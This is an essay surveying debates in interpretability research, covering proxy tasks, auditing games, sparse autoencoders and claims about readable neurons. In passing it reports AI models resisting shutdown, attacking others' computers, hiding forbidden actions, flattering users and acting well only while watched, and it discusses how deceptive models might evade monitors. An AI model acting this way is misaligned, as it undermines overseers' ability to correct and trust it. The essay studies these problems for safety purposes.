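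Another reason is that AI systems have caused real incidents, including attacks on other people's computers and attempts to hide forbidden actions, and someone has to work out why and explain it to the public. Lindsey argues that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment, because alignment training often generalises poorly.

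These are good reasons to want better tools, but not evidence that the team has them. In Anthropic's investigation of the security exercises, the evidence from the model's internals was only suggestive, and the investigators trusted the model's written reasoning and answers more. Lindsey's point about monitoring explains why that could change. Because the horizon is short, people can check this. By the middle of 2028 it should be clear whether monitors that read activations have caught misbehaviour that monitors that read text missed.

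DeepMind's team allows more time, about ten years, for its work to become useful, but it gives extra weight to the next two to five in case artificial general intelligence arrives by then. It would want frequent feedback even if it expected to have twenty years, because it thinks feedback speeds up research.

### What has changed since 2022

The newer proposals repeat much of what Räuker, Casper and their colleagues had asked for, and partly acknowledge this. Smith and colleagues name Casper among the people who made these points before them, and Orgad and colleagues cite Casper for the point that weak evaluation holds back practical tools. They also share Casper's complaint that researchers judge interpretability methods only by comparing them with each other.

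| Remedy from 2022–2023 | Newer version | What researchers have done |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods on useful tasks | Proxy tasks; tested actions | Anthropic uses internals in audits before release |
| Compare with any method that does the job | Simplest method first; prompting and fine-tuning as baselines | AxBench and *AuditBench* made such comparisons |
| Plant known faults and look for them | Models with a known hidden goal | Human teams and AI agents have played auditing games |
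| Work on realistic problems | Large models and natural data; a higher bar for toy models | Some work on commercial models, but many studies still use small ones |
| Automate the search for explanations | AI agents that investigate models | Agents can run audits, but often fail to use the evidence their tools provide |
| Report random and worst cases | Not among the six points | Korznikov and colleagues, among others, compared SAEs with random versions |

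Orgad and colleagues' checklist should also have included the last remedy, which is to report how often a method fails on cases that somebody else picked. A researcher could meet all six of the checklist's points with one well-chosen success, as long as it generalised a little, and reporting the failure rate would make this much harder.

DeepMind's main addition is a way to decide when to stop. Its time limit and order of methods affect what researchers do next, whereas Räuker and Casper explained how to judge finished work. The North Star is also new in this form, since researchers must explain why success on a present-day model would matter for a different, more capable one. Orgad and colleagues add an explanation of why individual researchers had ignored earlier advice, and they also consider people outside AI companies who might use the results.

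The proposals differ on what the practical benefit should be. Casper wanted to judge work by how much it improves safety relative to capabilities, and DeepMind's North Stars all concern making advanced AI go well. Orgad and colleagues count better performance as a benefit in itself, so an insight that made models more capable but no safer would be a success under their definition.

### Does the metric crowd out understanding?

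In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh objects that the pragmatic approach combines the disadvantages of two others: researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but have to compete with people who skip that work and only change the prompt. A field could judge research both by what it teaches people about how a model works and by whether it improves a measurable result, but yogesh expects the second standard to replace the first because measurable improvements are easier to see. The research that survives would then be whatever beat the baseline, even if other research taught people more.

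The main example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which yogesh thinks may fail on both counts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description, so an NLA does not reveal a mechanism. Because an NLA can invent things, yogesh also doubts that it is safe to use as a monitor. The first objection is convincing, but the second is weaker because agents with an NLA beat the baselines in the auditing game, even though most of their audits failed.

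DeepMind's team had anticipated the general objection. Smith and colleagues argue that a proxy task can measure understanding directly. Such tasks include finding a model's hidden goal, predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from acting deceptively, and designing an input by hand that will fool it. Researchers can also use an explanation of a mechanism to predict what will happen when they interfere with that mechanism. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses requests, removing that direction should make the model answer harmful ones.

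A successful prediction does not always show understanding, as the team recognises in discussing a project by Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando. While studying why models make things up, they found SAE features that seemed to track whether the model knew anything about a person or thing in the text. Steering with these features could make the model invent facts instead of admitting ignorance, or claim not to know the answer to a simple question. The team notes that many methods can find a steering vector that disrupts such answers, so the effect alone would prove little. It was more impressed because the search that found the features had not involved refusals at all, so steering tested them on something they had not been selected for.

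The reply answers much of the objection if researchers apply the same care elsewhere, because an explanation then has to pass a test it could fail but does not have to beat a prompt. However, the team also believes that most contributions to safety at present are methods, since findings about today's models may not hold for future ones. Methods do have to beat the baselines, so by the team's own account, much of the work will succeed or fail on the comparison that worries yogesh.

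Losing that comparison is often a good reason to stop. By reading Gemini's reasoning, the researchers learned why it resisted shutdown without examining its internals, and a more elaborate method would have wasted their time. But a comparison on today's models favours methods that work on today's models. If Lindsey is right that written reasoning is becoming less informative, a technique for reading activations could lose to simply reading the text now and still be needed in a few years. The DeepMind team can allow for this by adding restrictions to a proxy task. For instance, researchers can imitate studying a system whose output humans cannot judge by showing a model's output only to a weaker model and not looking at it themselves. Similarly, they could hide the written reasoning and compare the methods again.

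## The dispute over complete understanding as a goal

Practical tasks can show whether a tool works today, but not whether researchers should still try to explain a whole network. Nobody has fully explained a network of any practical use, and supporters of the goal don't expect to soon. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind gave up the goal in 2025, and Anthropic's team now puts nearer-term work first. Others think the goal is still worth pursuing, and since October 2026 researchers at Goodfire have argued that networks are much easier to understand than the field had believed.

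The goal comes from an analogy with programming. A skilled programmer can sometimes take a compiled program and work out readable source code that does the same thing, and researchers hoped to do this for transformers. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives an example of what part of the result might look like. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one circuit leads from "Dallas" to "Texas", and another leads from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits, of which researchers had found only a small number, by hand.

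### Can the explanation be short enough?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued against complete understanding as a goal in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a large network is a complex system, like a brain, and that nobody can compress such a system into an explanation a person could grasp. A large model can take up a terabyte, about a million times as much as a long novel. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across whole layers of activations, an approach Hendrycks helped develop.

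A language model's size alone doesn't settle whether complete understanding is a realistic goal, because much of what the model stores is presumably facts. Researchers could explain how it retrieves facts without listing them all, just as a reader can learn how an encyclopaedia is arranged without memorising its articles. But knowing the arrangement would not reveal a dangerous article that somebody had slipped in. Similarly, a short explanation of a network is likely to leave out a hidden trigger or rare bad behaviour, and finding those is the main safety reason for wanting a complete explanation.

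Potts replies to the general form of this argument, that faithful explanations become too complex to be useful as systems grow more complex. Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists are not giving up. But being able to measure everything in a network doesn't guarantee a short explanation of it. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center more or less understand the models in *AlgZoo* that have up to 32 parameters, but they could not fully explain one with 432. Biology is also a poor example to support complete understanding as a goal, since biologists have cured diseases with a very partial understanding of the body.

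People may also learn things from a network that they can't put into words. The chess players who learned new concepts from a machine did so by solving puzzles, without a verbal explanation. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the players got better at the puzzles and seemed to grasp some of the ideas, but how fully they understood them was hard to evaluate. Learning this way is fine for chess but less useful for safety, where somebody has to check the explanation. The physicist Mario Krenn, quoted in the same article, expects computers to find solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand, but thinks AI tools might break those solutions into manageable chunks. If AI systems explain the solutions, the limits of human memory matter less, but people then have to trust the AI systems.

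### Why a clean result would not prove honesty

Neel Nanda makes a narrower objection in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argues that neither interpretability nor black-box testing is likely to become reliable enough to rule out deception in systems much smarter than people. To show that a model is not deceptive, researchers would have to know that they had looked everywhere and recognised whatever they saw. If they don't know this, failing to find deception is much weaker evidence that there is none.

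Nanda therefore recommends combining several imperfect safeguards rather than depending on a single one. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's text misses 20% of deceptions, and one that reads its activations misses 30%. If they fail independently, together they miss only 6%. Independence is a strong assumption, since a model that has learned to hide something may get past both. Still, someone who doubts that complete understanding will arrive can want interpretability research anyway, because even an imperfect monitor can catch deceptions that another misses.

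Superposition is the best-known technical obstacle to complete understanding. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores three features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the dot product of the activations with its direction is 1. If the second feature is also present with strength 1, the activations become (0.5, 0.87) and the same dot product falls to 0.5, although the first feature has not changed. A researcher who knows all three directions can allow for this. In a real model, nobody knows all the directions, and an SAE only estimates them.

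Networks can also compensate for damage, which researchers call self-repair. When Wang and colleagues removed the attention heads that supply the recipient's name in GPT-2 small, other heads partly replaced them. Suppose one head adds 3 to the model's preference for "Mary", and a backup head adds nothing until the first is removed, then adds 2. Removing the first head lowers the preference by only 1, so a researcher who relies on ablation will underestimate that head's effect and probably overlook the backup.

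Another problem is approximation error. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, wrote that replacing a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction usually makes the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers make this hard to see by reporting the loss (the error in predicting the next token) on an ordinary scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0 but is far worse, because the last small improvements take the most computing power. Nanda replied that the conversion into computing power is difficult to do well, and that SAEs could be useful despite their errors. That is a fair defence of a practical tool, but a complete explanation must also cover whatever the SAE leaves out.

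Finally, most research on circuits explains how a model chooses one token, while an AI agent may work for hours, reading its own notes and the output of other programs. Suppose an explanation accounts for 99.9% of a model's token choices, and its failures are independent. The chance that it accounts for every choice in a run of 10,000 tokens is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. Most of the exceptions won't matter, but some could, because an agent can delete a file with only a few tokens.

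### Amodei's target for 2027

Amodei accepts that the field is far from its goal. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the features covered at most 3% of them. He considers the work urgent partly because models may learn to deceive people, and he compares testing for this from the outside to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He also thinks that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, so interpretability researchers may have little time.

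Amodei wants a check-up for AI models, like a brain scan, that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Anthropic set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei himself bet on a longer timeline, with a reliable scan for very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years.

The 2027 target now looks out of reach without a sudden improvement. In the auditing game of May 2026, agents with Anthropic's new tool but no training data failed in at least 85% of audits. METR's reviewers were not confident in October that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It would also be hard to say when Anthropic had met the target, because nobody has a list of a model's problems to measure "most" against. Missing the target would not refute the longer bet, which runs to 2035.

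The medical comparison also supports aiming for less than complete understanding. A radiologist can find a tumour without knowing how the brain produces speech, and a scan for deception might work without explaining the rest of the network. Amodei acknowledges a gap between theory and practical value, and asks what anyone would do with a full list of concepts and circuits. So the essay is a good argument for better diagnosis, which DeepMind's team also wants, but a weaker one for reverse-engineering whole networks. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic planned to sell interpretability to industries where companies have to explain their decisions.

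### Discoveries that nobody planned

Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of complete understanding more directly in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One of Gao's reasons is that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. An honest model and one that behaves well only while someone is watching may give identical answers, and understanding their mechanisms would allow researchers to tell them apart.

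In the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers could not rule out that their steering vectors had weakened the model's ethical concern as well as its recognition of tests. A full account of what those vectors do would have settled the question. But the account would have had to cover only the parts of the model involved, and an experiment that took less work might also have settled it.

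Gao also expects real understanding to hold up better than today's practical tools when future models fail in unforeseen ways. That is plausible, but researchers formed much of their picture of polysemantic neurons from one old image classifier, InceptionV1, and Cammarata, who helped form that picture, now thinks they misread the network. A theory of current models could mislead people about later ones in the same way.

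David Bau, who leads an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, defends curiosity as a reason for the research, on the view that people cannot plan breakthroughs by starting from their uses. Potts gives examples of fields that people once called irrelevant, including number theory before modern encryption and information theory before digital communication. SAEs are a small example within interpretability, since they adapt an existing technique from signal processing.

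One weakness of the historical argument is that it lists only fields that succeeded, because the ones that didn't have been forgotten. Number theorists also worked for centuries before anyone used their results to encrypt messages, whereas Amodei was hoping for results within a few years. More importantly, if nobody can foresee what the research will be good for, it can't be counted on to make AI safe in time. Bau's argument is a good reason for universities to support interpretability as a science, but it doesn't show that people whose aim is safety should put it ahead of their other options.

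Potts seems to accept something close to this, and advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety". In August 2025 he still had no safety success to cite. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed it from the model's behaviour. OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions, and as far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis. Anthropic has since come closer to a success by using Claude Opus 4.6's internals to help trace a language-switching fault to its training data, although the fault was not dangerous.

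Potts has better examples of interpretability improving models. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of explaining image classifiers to find a classifier that set a record on ImageNet. Potts also answers sceptics who cite Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that simple methods with more computing power end up beating methods built on human knowledge. Early transformers represented each token's absolute position in the text. Researchers studied the limits of this scheme and replaced it with schemes that work for much longer texts, which scaling up the old one would not have achieved. But Potts counts this work as interpretability only "in a broad sense", and nobody had to reverse-engineer a whole network to do it, so the examples show that analysis is useful without showing that complete understanding is the right goal.

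If Potts's job depended on judging how risky a model was, he would rely on adversarial testing of its behaviour for now, and invest in interpretability to prepare for when those tests begin to fail. Nanda's advice to combine safeguards is similar. Much of the practical disagreement is therefore about how many people should work on the ambitious version of interpretability, and it is easy to defend having a small share of researchers do so. As Potts says, people who prefer to wait and see should hope that somebody else is not waiting.

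### Lessons from neuroscience

Some researchers want to keep the aim and improve the science. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, argue that researchers too often find the parts that cause a behaviour and stop there, without saying what those parts do. Neuroscientists had the same problem, and dealt with it by explaining a system at several levels. Vilas and colleagues use four, with the recall of facts as their example:

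| Level | What it specifies | Example: "The capital of France is" |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | What the system does, and why | Given a subject and a relation, supply the missing attribute |
| Algorithm | The steps | Raise the scores of attributes linked to the subject and to the relation, combine them and pick the highest |
| Primitives | The basic operations behind each step | A memory that matches a pattern and returns associated information |
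| Implementation | The parts of the network that carry them out | MLP or attention layers |

Each level limits what can be true at the others. Suppose "France" adds 3 to the scores of both "Paris" and "French", while "capital" adds 2 to "Paris" and "Rome". "Paris" scores highest, with 5. If the model works this way, removing the part that handles "capital" should leave "Paris" and "French" tied at 3. If the model answers "Rome" instead, either the proposed algorithm is wrong or the researcher removed the wrong part. A researcher who had only located an important layer could not have made this prediction.

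Vilas and colleagues call for "severe tests", meaning tests that a proposed mechanism would very probably fail if it were wrong. They suggest that the link between tracing facts and editing them was weak because researchers had not spelled out what the MLP layers do, and that a fuller account might have led to better edits. Later work by Guo and colleagues partly supports this, because their fuller account of how a model recalls facts led to longer-lasting edits, at least for facts about athletes.

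Neuroscience also gives reason to be wary of working only from the bottom up. Supporters of projects to map the brain's connections in detail expected the maps to lead to explanations of thought. Critics say these efforts "overpromised and underdelivered", partly because a circuit rarely corresponds to a single mental function. Vilas and colleagues recommend working from the bottom up and the top down at once. This is good advice, but their framework mostly describes what a finished explanation should contain and helps less with finding the right algorithm, which Casper had identified as the hard part.

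*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also mentions that different teams of neuroscientists analysed the same brain data to answer the same question and got different results. Interpretability researchers could run a similar test by giving several teams the same network. Something like this has already happened by accident, when two attempts to explain the transformer in Casper's challenge gave fairly different accounts.

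### Three standards for an explanation

Lee and colleagues want explanations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Researchers should be able to test an explanation with an experiment that could prove it wrong, find the same mechanism under other conditions, and use the explanation to predict what will happen in new ones.

They illustrate this with a model that translates a sentence about a doctor into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Suppose every doctor in its training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that pushes the model towards the masculine form might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or simply to men. Both explanations fit the data. A sentence about a male nurse would distinguish them, because the neuron should activate if it detects men but not if it detects doctors.

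Lee and colleagues then rate four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts chosen by experts and base their answer on those | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show which tokens a model attends to | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. The "no" for SAEs reflects how much their features depend on the SAEs' training data. Lee and colleagues assigned the ratings by judgment, though, without a scoring procedure. Falsifiability is also a property of a claim more than of a method. The claim "this probe detects deception" is easy to test, but only once somebody says which texts the probe should flag. For this dispute, the table's biggest gap is that it leaves out circuits, the kind of explanation that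 people who want to reverse-engineer networks mostly look for.

### Goodfire's claim that neurons are readable

Cammarata rejects superposition as the main reason that neurons look confusing. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports Cammarata's new explanation of the famous neuron that responded to cats and cars, which is that it responds to a V shape found in both. Cammarata thinks most other puzzling neurons each grew outwards from a single idea. For example, one began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

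In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The 90% can't be compared directly with the roughly 1.7% of neurons that an OpenAI project started by Cammarata found interpretable in 2023, because the two figures measure different things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that the older count covered GPT-2 neurons for which a short description accounted for more than half of the variation in activity, which was true of 5,203 out of 307,000. The newer count depends on what an auditor accepts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats 90% as a rough indication.

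The technical evidence came in November from Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026). In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, they studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. When they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

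They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in words. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. A model could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of existing text. This last result is impressive because it is a prediction about new inputs that could easily have failed. The 95% accuracy is less impressive, since random text is easy to distinguish from text on the subject a neuron responds to most.

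Bushnaq's argument about computing power also applies to the 2.9%. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, more training could remove 0.3 of it, and each tenfold increase in computing power removes 30% of the removable part. A 2.9% rise in the loss is 0.058, which would make the model about as good as one trained with a third of the computing power. The true figure could be higher or lower, but a small percentage rise in the loss can be equivalent to a large cut in computing power.

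Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reported some independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Most of the cases that worried earlier researchers involve a neuron that fires in several contexts, but Shone and Dunlap looked at what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for both a password-cracking program and the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, since the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they tried neurons on safety tasks. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

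### Readable parts and an unreadable whole

Tigges and colleagues took their 2.9% from one model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by the same percentage. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rose in every family of ordinary, non-expert models:

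| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Growth in size | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Both sides can use these numbers. The number of neurons needed grew much more slowly than the size of the models, which is better than Hendrycks and Hiscott might lead one to expect. But 286,000 descriptions for a single token, even if accurate, are too many for a person to use as an explanation. Most of those neurons may be irrelevant to any one question. According to inneratom-ai, earlier work by the research lab Transluce showed that circuits built from neurons can be small and still faithful. Someone still has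 to find the right circuit for each question.

In the expert model, Tigges and colleagues left untouched a "shared expert" that processes every token. Including it, inneratom-ai found that their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. A better way of choosing neurons reduced this to 12%.

In 2024, Chris Olah asked in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread how researchers would get from understandable pieces to an understanding of the whole model. Goodfire's results improve understanding of the pieces but do not answer that question. This probably explains why Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center could respond to Cammarata's essay by writing that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of top models. Hilton seems to be assessing understanding of the whole model, while Cammarata is assessing understanding of its pieces. Newsroom America also reports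 that Potts called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found it interesting but not a significant update. Cammarata agrees that it is not a full solution and that combinations of neurons may still matter.

Readable neurons would not rule out superposition in the residual stream, which could hold more features than it has dimensions even if the neurons that write to it each have one function. Attention heads also write to the residual stream, and the neuron studies do not explain them.

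Goodfire has a commercial stake in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This stake is a reason to want outside checks, and inneratom-ai has promised a study that tests the 90% figure.

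### Results that would change minds

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) proposes a hard test for Goodfire's descriptions. Researchers would try them on unusual texts, such as gibberish, attempts to jailbreak the model, and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. To pass, the descriptions would have to predict the model's behavior more accurately than someone could from reading the prompt alone. If they passed, Potts would have a good reason to stop calling the claim a hunch. If they worked only on ordinary text, they would be least useful on the unusual texts, where safety researchers most need them.

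To persuade Hendrycks and Hiscott, researchers would have to explain a useful model in full and show that the explanation grows much more slowly than the model. They could replace more and more of the network with a program written from the explanation and, as Bushnaq suggests, express the damage as an equivalent loss of computing power. Testing Nanda's doubt would instead require auditors to examine many models, only some of them deceptive. The auditors would have to miss almost none of the deceptive models and raise few false alarms, even when the developers had trained the models to defeat the method.

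Optimists should worry most about failure on small networks. If many AI agents with plenty of time and computing power still could not explain the 432-parameter model in *AlgZoo*, the failure would be hard to blame on a shortage of researchers or the size of commercial models, and Gao and Amodei would have much less reason to expect success on larger models.

Bau's position is harder to test, because anyone who values curiosity for the unforeseeable discoveries it leads to can always say that they haven't come yet. Bau could still be right, but funders can't decide how much to spend on the research from its results alone. They have to compare it with whatever else the same people could be doing.
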